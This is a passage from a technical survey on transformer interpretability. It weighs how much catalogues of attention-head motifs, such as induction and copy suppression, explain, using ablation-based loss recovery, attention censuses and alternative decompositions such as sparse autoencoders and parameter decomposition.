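Even if researchers correctly described every job of every catalogued head, the catalogue might cover only a small part of what a model does. Critics argue that this is the case today. Whether they are right depends on the measure. Researchers have measured shares of a model's loss, attention and parameters, and a motif can account for a large share of one and a tiny share of another.

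### Loss recovered

To score an explanation, researchers often ablate part of a model, restore only what the explanation covers, and see how much of the damage goes away. The result is the loss recovered. In the notation used here, the formula in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{full}}},$$

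where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{ablated}}$ the loss after the ablation, and $L_{\text{explained}}$ the loss with only the explained part restored. A perfect explanation scores 100 per cent. One that does no better than the ablation scores zero, and a misleading one can score below zero.

The score is relative to whatever the researchers ablated. Removing the direct contribution of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small raises the average loss by 0.0102 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), from about 3.03. The copy-suppression rule recovers 82 per cent of that, or 0.0084 nats. For the whole model, a natural starting point is a uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which has a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 = 10.82$. The model's entire computation is therefore worth 7.79 nats, and the rule's share of it is

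$$\frac{0.0084}{7.79} \approx 0.1\%.$$

So the same rule explains most of the head's effect and about a thousandth of the model's. Because of self-repair, adding up these figures for all 144 heads would not give the share due to attention. But a high score for one head is very weak evidence of how much of the model is explained.

### What to put in a component's place

The score also depends on how researchers ablate. There are three common methods:

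- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some collection of texts.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component produced on another, randomly chosen text.

A head's output on text $x$ is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the text. Zero ablation removes both terms and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so the two methods measure different kinds of importance, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for later layers. Resampling keeps the output within its normal range but makes it carry information about a different text.

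Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage from replacing a component's output. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the component carried. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the text as a different text or give later layers contradictory signals. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that damages the model least. No replacement chosen independently of the text can do better on average, since a random choice among values cannot beat the best single value.

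They compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. For the median head or feedforward network, ablation with the best constant did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. If they are right about spoofing, most of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component on this task is unrelated to the information the component carries.

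A harsher ablation makes the same explanation look better. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, or 3.2 when only the explained part is working. If the ablated loss is 10, the explanation recovers 97 per cent of the loss that ablation adds. If the ablated loss is 4, it recovers 80 per cent, and if it is 3.4, only 50 per cent.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss against a zero-ablation baseline. But when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The first figure is high because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

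The choice of ablation method does not always matter this much. When Bair and colleagues removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most to a set of school mathematics problems, performance dropped by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation. That difference is well within the variation between samples.

Where researchers intervene can matter more. A layer's output matrix mixes the results of all its heads, so zeroing a slice of the layer's output after this step removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that on a copying task, this mistake produced head scores with a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones. The two sets of scores had none of their top five heads in common.

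### How much the induction account recovered in 2022

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to score a motif in this way with a method called *causal scrubbing*. A researcher states a hypothesis about which inputs matter to each step of a computation. The method then replaces each input that should not matter with its value from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should barely change.

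*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this in 2022 to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward networks. The test covered only predictions made from tokens after which induction tends to help more than word-pair statistics do. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160 nats, and it rose to 0.213 when the model's two induction heads received unrelated text, leaving a difference of 0.053 nats to explain.

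The simple hypothesis was the textbook account, in which the induction heads' queries and values come only from the tokens themselves and their keys come only from a previous-token head. This hypothesis recovered 35 per cent. The researchers then refined it several times and tested each version's claims about values, queries and keys, both separately and together.

| What the induction heads may read | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
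|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hypothesis | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Also the first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from unrelated text | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| The same, using the last three tokens for queries and keys | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also the real attention of the previous-token head and three heads that find copies of the current token | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| The same three heads, treated as if they read only the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
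| Also a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The 91 per cent version scores highest but is the weakest claim, because it lets four first-layer heads run normally without explaining what they do. The researchers therefore looked for a more specific version, and their final one includes a rule for curly quotation marks, full stops and the words "a", "an" and "to", because the previous-token head often attends elsewhere around them.

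These results support the basic picture of induction, and the pieces it was missing turned out to be understandable. They are discouraging for short catalogue entries, though, because raising the share recovered from 35 to 89 per cent took a much longer description. Both figures come from a model with 16 heads, on tokens picked to favour the hypothesis. The researchers say all the versions recover less when every token is included.

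Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in this score, as they can in the 82 per cent figure for copy suppression. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a measure without this problem when they reported 28.2 per cent for the simple account.

### When other heads can do the same job

In larger models, ablating only the best examples of a motif can badly underestimate how much the motif contributes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured the loss on a block of tokens and then on its repetition, which a model can predict by copying. Removing five induction heads raised the loss on the second block from 0.21 to 7.65 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.20 to 0.62 in GPT-2 Medium.

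The effect of removing only the five heads doesn't show that induction heads hardly matter in the larger model, because the five belong to a bigger group of connected heads. Removing the whole group raised the loss to 11.70, almost as high as on the first block. Removing the group but leaving the five in place raised it to 9.48. The other members can therefore largely replace the five, but not the other way round. A score for "the induction heads" thus depends on how many heads the researcher counts.

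### A census of attention in Mistral-7B

Another approach is to measure how much attention goes to the tokens that known motifs pick out. In November 2026, Mark Oskin of the University of Washington published a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. He then sorted each head's attention at 102,400 positions into twelve operations by which token it landed on.

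The table groups these operations. The shares exclude attention sinks, the default tokens on which heads place their attention weight when little in the context is relevant to them.

| Where the attention landed | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Other tokens up to 64 back | 37.2% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
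| Function tokens, such as articles and commas, 65 or more back (no operation) | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, format tokens and matching quotes or brackets | 5.8% |
| Induction: the token after an earlier match | 3.4% |
| Copying: an earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

Half of the induction share comes from exact matches and half from looser matches between internal states in the middle layers. The previous token and the induction and copying targets together receive 14 per cent of the non-sink attention. This is a rough upper limit on how much three of the best-established motifs account for on this text, because a head can attend to the right token and then write something else.

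Very few heads specialise. The median head's main operation accounts for 23 per cent of its non-sink attention, and Oskin rated 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. The main operation was reading distant content words in 490 heads and reading the previous token in 214. Six other operations, including induction and copying, were the main operation in only 43 heads combined.

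The categories exaggerate how strongly this supports the objection that heads do several jobs. A head that always attends to the subject of the sentence would sometimes attend three tokens back and sometimes thirty. The census would then split that one job between several distance bands and rate the head as diffuse. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local readers.

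The model has recognisable induction heads. Head 0 of layer 18 puts about half of its attention on tokens that follow an earlier match. Across all heads, tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times as much attention as was usual for their distance, and tokens that followed a two-token match received 3.8 times as much. D'Angelo and colleagues had derived this kind of preference for longer matches from small models trained on synthetic sequences. Its appearance in a 7-billion-parameter model processing novels is some support for that catalogue entry.

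### What the census cannot measure

Attention weights do not determine how much a head writes. If a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to a token whose transformed vector has length 0.5, and 5 per cent to one whose vector has length 20, the second token contributes about twice as much as the first (a length of 1 compared with about 0.5). Oskin also did not ablate any heads, so the census does not show how the model's predictions would change without a given operation.

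He tested whether the attended tokens help to predict the model's output. Sixteen heads read from earlier occurrences of the current word, which suggested a rule of copying whatever followed the word there. Adding this rule to a simple forecaster raised its agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. The same kind of rule, built from heads that read the current token, the previous token or the tokens 9 to 16 back, added at most 0.08 points. A small share of attention can therefore be unusually informative. However, the comparison favours copying because it only credits tokens that the model could copy from the text. A head that helps the model to work out the grammar of a sentence would score nothing.

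These shares also depend on the choice of text. Computer code and legal contracts repeat exact phrases more often than novels do, so induction would probably account for a larger share there. Oskin notes that passage length affects how much attention goes to sinks and to distant content.

### Attention sinks

Leaving out sinks affects every number in the table. In Mistral, sinks took 60 per cent of all the attention, and 84 per cent in layer 2, so induction's share of the total is only about 1.4 per cent. Sinks are also large outside Mistral. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in one standard model the first of 160 tokens received about half of the attention, which is about eighty times what it would get if attention were spread equally.

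There is a good reason to set this attention aside. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) starts from earlier findings that the vector a head reads from the first token is close to zero. If $a_0$ is the weight on that token and $v_j = x_j W_V$ is the vector read from token $j$, the head's output before the final matrix is then

$$\sum_{j} a_j v_j \;\approx\; (1 - a_0) \sum_{j \ne 0} \frac{a_j}{1 - a_0}\, v_j .$$

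The sum on the right is what the head would read without the sink, and $1 - a_0$ scales that sum. A head with 90 per cent of its attention on the sink writes a tenth as much as it would without the sink.

However, suppressing its output when there is nothing to add is still part of a head's operation. An induction head that did not do this when there was no match would add noise to almost every prediction. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which the heads that attend most to sinks seem largely redundant, yet removing the beginning-of-text token can badly damage a model that learned to rely on it. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites an argument that sinks in models of images and text carry global information that affects the output. If so, some of the attention that the census excludes carries information that the model uses.

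Oskin's definition of a sink is also broad, including all line breaks and the first 64 positions of each passage. An induction head would therefore get no credit for copying a name from the opening sentence, nor would a head like the one Luger and colleagues found get credit for copying line breaks in rhyming verse.

### The feedforward networks

A complete catalogue of attention heads would still leave out the feedforward networks. In the standard design, with a residual stream of width $d$, the heads in a layer together use four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ parameters. The feedforward network uses one matrix to expand the vector to width $4d$ and another to bring it back to width $d$, for a total of $8d^2$ parameters. The feedforward network therefore has two-thirds of the parameters, which matches the estimate by Elhage and colleagues.

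Parameter count does not measure computation, since a large component could be doing simple work. But some tasks in the earlier comparisons, including the greater-than task and the recall of memorised answers, depended on feedforward networks, so a list of head motifs cannot fully explain how a model does them.

Feedforward networks seem to matter even for copying, the best-known function of attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction head in each of eight small models, then the feedforward network in the same layer. Removing the network hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia 70M, for instance, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the network and by 1.41 without the head. This is weak evidence about which of them does the copying, because an entire network is much larger than one head, and the head was removed by zero ablation,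 with all the drawbacks of that method. But it does suggest that an induction head needs the components around it to work, and a catalogue entry for the head omits them.

A head catalogue also leaves out how the heads are connected. It lists the previous-token head and the induction head separately, but they are useful because of the circuit they form together. Researchers could add entries for common circuits and for feedforward operations, but they would first have to decide which units to describe. None of these studies restores all the known motifs at once in a model of practical size and measures how much of the whole model's loss is recovered, so there is still no overall figure for the catalogue's coverage.

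### Is average loss the right measure?

Defenders of the catalogue can reply that average loss is a poor guide to what matters. Most tokens are predictable from grammar and common phrases, so a skill the model uses only occasionally hardly affects the average.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) compared a standard model with models that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. When a rare pair of tokens has already appeared in the same text, a model can find the second token by looking back. Such cases made up 1.7 per cent of tokens. On these, the fixed-memory models had losses 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the standard model, while on all other tokens the differences ranged from −0.02 to +0.04 nats.

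The best fixed-memory model's loss was 0.12 nats higher than the standard model's on the rare pairs and 0.02 nats lower elsewhere, so its average loss was slightly lower. The rare pairs barely affect the average. Even if a model lost five nats on every one of them, its average loss would rise by only 0.085. But the fixed-memory model was clearly worse at using a document. When the researchers replaced an answer in the document and prompted the models with the four words before it, the standard model produced the new answer 73.8 per cent of the time and the fixed-memory model 60.3 per cent.

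*Zoology* (2023) found that this kind of recall accounted for 82 per cent of the gap in prediction quality between standard attention and another efficient design. A skill can therefore explain most of the difference between two models while contributing little to either model's loss.

The reply is weaker for induction in general, because ordinary text often repeats common pairs. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that induction could predict 31.7 per cent of the tokens in their training data. They trained a one-billion-parameter model without any training signal on those tokens. After 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for an ordinary model. Withholding the signal on the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave a loss of 2.70, so the amount of training data does not explain the gap.

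A difference of 1.09 nats is more than 100 times the 0.0102 for head 10.7. It probably overstates how much copying contributes, because the altered model still received a training signal whenever a repeat would have been wrong, which discouraged repetition in general. Its accuracy at continuing repeated natural text fell during training. Even so, induction probably contributes far more to a model's predictions than its 3.4 per cent of attention in the census suggests. For this motif, the best reply to the objection may be that the loss is large.

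### Does induction matter for in-context learning?

A related reply is that a motif can be vital for in-context learning but have little effect on average loss. The evidence on induction heads suggests nearly the opposite.

Part of the confusion comes from the term "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss as a text goes on, while most people now use it for the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured both in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers identify function-vector heads by taking a head's average output on prompts with correct examples and inserting it into a prompt where the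 examples' answers are shuffled. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each type while keeping the leading heads of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads caused a large drop. Induction heads mattered more for the fall in loss between early and late tokens in all but the smallest models.

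In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. They also measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing through the text, which makes sense because a longer text offers more to copy, while the damage from removing function-vector heads started higher and then levelled off. Olsson and colleagues' measure is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which does not change if an ablation raises the loss equally at every position. Function-vector heads can therefore matter a great deal to average loss without affecting that measure.

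Şahin and colleagues' altered model provides similar evidence. It was much worse at copying than the ordinary model, but did better on tasks where the answer did not appear in the prompt, getting 22.1 per cent right against 15.1 per cent. Strong induction heads therefore don't seem necessary for learning such tasks from examples.

Induction heads can still be indispensable when a task consists of spotting repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting all induction heads to zero in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reduced their accuracy on synthetic sequences to chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. So a catalogue entry should state which kind of in-context learning a motif supports.

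### Rare behaviour

The behaviour people care about most may be too rare to noticeably affect a loss-recovered score. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and an explanation is wrong by 10 nats on that token. The error adds only 0.00001 nats to the average loss, so an explanation could recover 99.9 per cent of the loss and still miss the behaviour completely.

This is a good argument against using average loss as the only standard, and it counts against whole-model explanations as much as against catalogues. It does not show that a catalogue would do better. Researchers found most known motifs because they recur, often by testing heads on repeated random tokens or simple sentences about two people. This procedure does not favour the parts of a model responsible for rare and dangerous behaviour. Some of those parts may be ordinary copying heads in an unusual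 role, but others may lie in the feedforward networks or in heads rated as diffuse in the census.

The replies also change the catalogue's purpose from explaining a whole model to predicting what a particular head will do on a particular kind of text. Most of a model's parameters lie outside the catalogue, which is unacceptable for the first purpose however importance is measured, but acceptable for the second if the predictions come true. For predicting what heads do, Merullo and colleagues' successful repair of the coloured-objects circuit matters more than any share of attention or loss.

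## Whether motifs survive a different decomposition of the model

A catalogue of head motifs describes what individual attention heads do, but engineers chose to divide attention layers into heads, and the computation a model learns may not follow that division. If researchers can divide the same model into other parts and explain it equally well, the catalogue may reflect how engineers built the model rather than how it computes. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that nobody has a clear enough account of what the units of computation in a neural network are, and that this problem is deeper than it looks.

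A simple case shows how arbitrary the division can be. Suppose two heads in the same layer have identical attention weights $a_{ij}$. Together they write

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W^{1}_{OV} + \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W^{2}_{OV} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j \left(W^{1}_{OV} + W^{2}_{OV}\right).$$

When two heads have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the rest of the model. If one head copies names and the other copies numbers, they could swap some of the names for some of the numbers without changing any of the model's predictions. This isn't possible when the heads attend to different tokens, because each head has its own softmax. The division into heads is therefore most meaningful where heads have clearly different attention patterns.

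The objection conflates two questions. The first is whether the head is the right unit, so that a single head carries out a whole operation and does nothing else. The second is whether the same operation appears when researchers describe the model in different units. If three heads shared the work of induction, the catalogue would need to list more locations, but its description of induction would still be correct. The problem would be much more serious if induction appeared only in descriptions that start from heads.

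### Features in place of heads

Of the alternative decompositions, sparse autoencoders change the least, because they keep the heads' attention patterns and decompose only the attention layer's output. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* describes an early experiment on the second attention layer of a two-layer model. About 5 per cent of the features in use belonged to one family, each predicting a particular token by induction. Induction therefore reappeared without being built into the method, but it was split into many features, one per token. If other operations also need a feature for every token in the vocabulary, an autoencoder for a large model might have to be impractically wide.

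Kissane and colleagues used such features to re-examine the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. Researchers had thought that the model found the right name by tracking the names' positions. The features suggested that it instead tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". This correction changes the account of what information the heads pass on, but not which heads are in the circuit or their order. A catalogue entry for these heads would have been wrong about that information, and studying the heads alone had not exposed the mistake.

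Autoencoders can answer only part of the objection, because they take the attention patterns as given. They can show that several heads contribute to one feature, but not whether those heads share a rule for where to attend.

### Thousands of narrow heads

He and colleagues replaced the attention patterns as well. In low-rank sparse attention, a substitute layer learns to produce the same output as the original attention layer from the same input. It has thousands of narrow heads, and each can write in only one direction, $w_o$. What a narrow head writes at position $i$ is

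$$z_i\, w_o, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, (x_j w_v),$$

where $w_v$ is the single direction it reads. Only the heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute at each position. In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 narrow heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 of them contribute at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace 32, and 128 contribute.

The researchers searched the substitute layers for known motifs, mainly by path patching. In Pythia 160M they found induction heads, name movers, successor heads, copy-suppression heads and attention sinks. Most were narrower than the originals, with separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations, Italian text and the token "ve", and separate previous-token heads for "make" and for "can" or "could".

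They also found operations that no list of whole heads would contain. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", six narrow heads bring the two numbers to the final position. For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and another to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way, from a last digit of 2 and the overlapping ranges 55–99 and 38–63. A description of whole heads as "moving numbers to the end" would have left out how the layer encodes those numbers.

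He and colleagues also estimated how much each original head contributes to each narrow one. In Pythia 160M, about half of the narrow heads get more than 90 per cent of their output from a single original head. Another quarter need two original heads to reach that level, and the rest need three or more. Elsewhere they report that 25 per cent of units are spread across heads, but that figure seems to count only this last group. If the heads that need two are also counted as spread out, a single original head is the right unit of analysis for only about half of the narrow heads.

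Two control experiments by He and colleagues are more favourable to the original heads. The substitute became much less accurate when it had fewer separate QK circuits than the original layer had heads, or when those circuits had fewer dimensions than the original ones. When the researchers reused the original QK circuits and kept them fixed during training, the substitute left 12.4 per cent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.2 per cent when training could adjust them. They take the difference as a sign that their method learns something the original circuits lack. But the difference is small, which suggests that the original heads' rules for where to attend were already nearly as good as the learned ones.

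The narrow heads are not fully independent, since groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share a QK circuit. He et al. tried giving each head its own smaller QK circuit, but accuracy suffered. In early attempts, they also found no narrow heads that feed into one another's queries or keys. This gap is especially significant for induction, because the method has recovered the copying step but not the link to a previous-token head.

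### Dividing the weight matrices

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's weights instead of its outputs. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c p_c^{\top} q_c .$$

Each piece reads one direction, $p_c$, and writes one direction, $q_c$. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method also requires that, on any given text, the model be able to work without the pieces it is not using.

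To enforce this, a second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token position. The estimate $g_c$ runs from 0 (not needed) to 1 (indispensable), and training pushes it down wherever possible. The model then runs with altered matrices,

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, p_c^{\top} q_c, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

and its predictions should stay almost the same for every choice of $m_c$ in the permitted range. If $g_c = 1$, the piece has to stay. If $g_c = 0$, anyone can remove it completely, partly or not at all.

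Allowing every combination matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If piece A raises a logit by 3 and piece B lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing. A method that removed all the unused pieces together would therefore label both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone would ruin the prediction. The stricter test also prevents the method from creating a separate piece for each text, as in a lookup table, because the pieces for other texts would interfere whenever they stayed switched on. Nobody can test every combination, so training tries some at random and uses an adversarial search to find the most damaging ones.

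The researchers applied the method to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. It split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces that the model ever uses, of which it needs an average of 205 at each token position. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original limit on pieces, the number in use, counted more strictly, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, two methods that learn features for the feedforward networks used more features whenever the limit allowed it. The stable count is a good sign for parameter decomposition, since the number of parts should not depend on how many the researchers allowed.

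But it does not yet describe the model equally well. When the model ran with only the pieces it supposedly needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after about 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A longer search also found combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose removal made the predictions far worse. The KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Heads do not introduce these errors, because they are the model's own parts and reproduce it exactly. The errors are worth accepting only if a rival decomposition is much easier to understand.

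### Previous-token attention in several heads at once

In this model, the query matrix of a layer is really six smaller matrices side by side, one per head, and so is the key matrix. A single piece can therefore affect all six heads. Take a query piece $p_a^{\top} q_a$ and a key piece $p_b^{\top} k_b$, and write $q_a^h$ and $k_b^h$ for the parts of $q_a$ and $k_b$ that belong to head $h$. Leaving out the scaling, this pair adds

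$$(x_i p_a^{\top})\; \left(q_a^{h}\, R_{i-j}\, (k_b^{h})^{\top}\right)\; (p_b x_j^{\top})$$

to the score with which head $h$ attends from position $i$ to position $j$. The first factor measures how active the query piece is at $i$, and the last measures how active the key piece is at $j$. The matrix $R_{i-j}$ rotates vectors by angles that depend on the distance between the two positions, which is how the model takes word order into account. The head's full score is the sum over all such pairs.

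The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces. The largest query piece is needed on 96.7 per cent of tokens, and the largest key piece on 99.8 per cent. Since both are active almost regardless of the words, their combined effect depends mainly on the middle factor, which varies with distance. Suppose, in two dimensions, that $R$ turns vectors by 60 degrees per token and the two vectors start 60 degrees apart. Their contribution can then be 1 at a distance of one token, 0.5 at two and −0.5 at three. A real head combines many rotations at different speeds, which can make the preference for nearby tokens much sharper.

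Bushnaq and colleagues found such a preference for this pair in several heads. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no such visible effect. Subtracting only the pair's contribution from the scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens in the heads that had shown it. One query piece and one key piece thus produce previous-token attention across several heads.

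A catalogue would list only one of these, head 1 of the second layer, as the previous-token head. This head has the strongest preference for the previous token, but gives that token only about 60 per cent of its attention on average. The previous-token heads that S and colleagues found in their small model gave it about 95 per cent. The label is therefore much more accurate in some models than in others. Here it is wrong because it leaves out much of what head 1 does, as well as other heads that also attend to the previous token.

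Some of head 1's remaining attention comes from the same query piece paired with a different key piece, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. The table shows four of the pairs the researchers examined in this layer.

| Query piece active on | Key piece active on | Resulting attention | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | To the last few tokens | Head 1, but also several others |
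| Nearly every token (same piece) | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks, some common words | To earlier boundaries in the text | Most heads, each over its own range of distances |
| "Is", "seems" and similar verbs | "It" | From the verb back to "it" | Head 3, then head 5 |
| "Is", "seems" and similar verbs (same piece) | "There", "here" and "it" | From the verb back to these words | Head 3, then head 5 |

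The query piece in the table's first two rows takes part in two different operations, depending on which key piece it is paired with, so a piece is not the same thing as an operation. In the last two rows, one head does most of the computation, which is the opposite extreme from previous-token attention. Even there the description is approximate, because the attention sometimes goes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

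The heads that share previous-token attention do not seem to be redundant, since the directions their OV circuits read from overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues cautiously suggest that each head brings forward different information from the previous token, which would let the layer read more of it than any one head could. A catalogue would describe the layer as having one rule for attending and several for writing.

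Part of the apparent sharing may come from the method. Imagine six heads with their own separate previous-token rules, all of whose queries happen to read the same direction $p$. Side by side, their six query pieces add up to

$$p^{\top}(q^{1}, q^{2}, \dots, q^{6}),$$

which is mathematically a single piece. The method prefers to use as few pieces as possible, so it would report one mechanism whether the heads had learned their rules together or separately. Removing that piece would then disable all six heads at once, so the ablation cannot decide between these possibilities. It does show that the heads depend on the same direction in the residual stream, and that looking at head 1 alone gives an incomplete picture.

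### Shared computation and attention superposition

These results seem to conflict with HeadVis, published a month later, in which Luger and colleagues said they knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. The disagreement arises mostly because Luger and colleagues count only operations that are not clearly visible in any single head. They exclude a group of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that jointly compute where to break a line, because each of those heads can be understood by itself.

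Previous-token attention in the small model seems to fail their test for the same reason. The computation spans several heads, but inspecting them one at a time would still reveal it. A plot of head 1's average attention shows its preference for the previous token, and several other heads in the layer show a weaker version.

Bushnaq and colleagues also avoid the word "superposition" here, but for a different reason. They reserve it for a layer that performs more computations than it has heads. Six heads could share three computations without meeting that condition.

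When readable heads share an operation, a catalogue entry can name all of them, and a standard test such as the previous-token score will find the main ones. An operation that no single head reveals is a bigger problem for a catalogue. Luger and colleagues would especially like to find an operation hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which looks easy to interpret when it is strongly active. A catalogue built from each head's strongest examples would be most likely to miss this kind of operation.

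### Known operations in new descriptions

The induction head on rhyming verse shows what can change in a motif's description and what can stay the same. In Luger and colleagues' example, a line ends with "gleam" and the head attends to the line break after "dream". They broke the attention score down into pairs of learned features, one for the current position and one for the attended position. In ordinary induction, the strongest pair would be "the current token is X" and "this token comes after X". Here it was a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

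In the same analysis of what the head writes, the strongest contribution linked a feature for "the current token is a line break" to one for "say a line break", so the copying step was the same as in an ordinary induction head. Other heads match words with their opposites, aunts with uncles, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the early-layer induction heads often match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers tend to match in these looser ways.

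This is good evidence that induction does not depend on describing text as tokens. If we describe the residual stream in learned features, we find the same operation and can state it more generally. But the example still divides attention into heads, so it answers only part of the objection.

Parameter decomposition provides a more independent test because it starts from weight matrices rather than recognised heads. Bushnaq and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method identified induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task. They also traced how their own model closes an angle bracket. In the third layer, they found a query specific to closing brackets that matches a key for an earlier opening bracket. Head catalogues record this kind of matching rule, but the method did not require this result.

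The most direct comparison with a known circuit comes from GPT-2 Small. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) learned the pieces of the weight matrices together with features of the model's activations, so that each piece is active only when its matching feature is. This ties the pieces to information that the model represents. They split all 72 of GPT-2 Small's weight matrices into 6,144 pieces each, 442,368 in total, and then looked for the Mary-and-John circuit, which had played no part in training the decomposition.

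The main steps of the circuit were there:

1. In head 3.0, an output piece is active on repeated names and other repeated tokens, as one would expect of a duplicate-token head.
2. In head 5.5, one of the two induction heads of its layer, a query piece is active on names and a key piece on tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. One of the head's output pieces also responded to induction in a separate test.
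3. The output pieces of both heads are among the strongest inputs to two value pieces of the inhibition head 8.6. Removing a query piece and a key piece of 8.6 from the weights largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name.
4. Output pieces of 8.6 feed into the queries of the name movers and the negative name movers.

So much of the circuit would probably not have reappeared if it were only a product of Wang and colleagues' search method. But the test is not fully independent of heads. Cao and colleagues combined query and key pieces head by head and organised their analysis around the roles that earlier researchers had assigned to those heads, rather than finding the circuit without using those roles.

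The induction pieces are also less precise than the motif. The key piece in head 5.5 represents only "a token after a name", so it does not separate the token after "John" from the token after "Mary". Something else must make that distinction, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly understand several similar pieces. The pieces found so far are parts of induction, but the decomposition has not yet isolated the matching rule that defines it.

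Cao and colleagues also applied the method of Bushnaq and colleagues to one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | Method of Cao and colleagues | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 68% | 37% |
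| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

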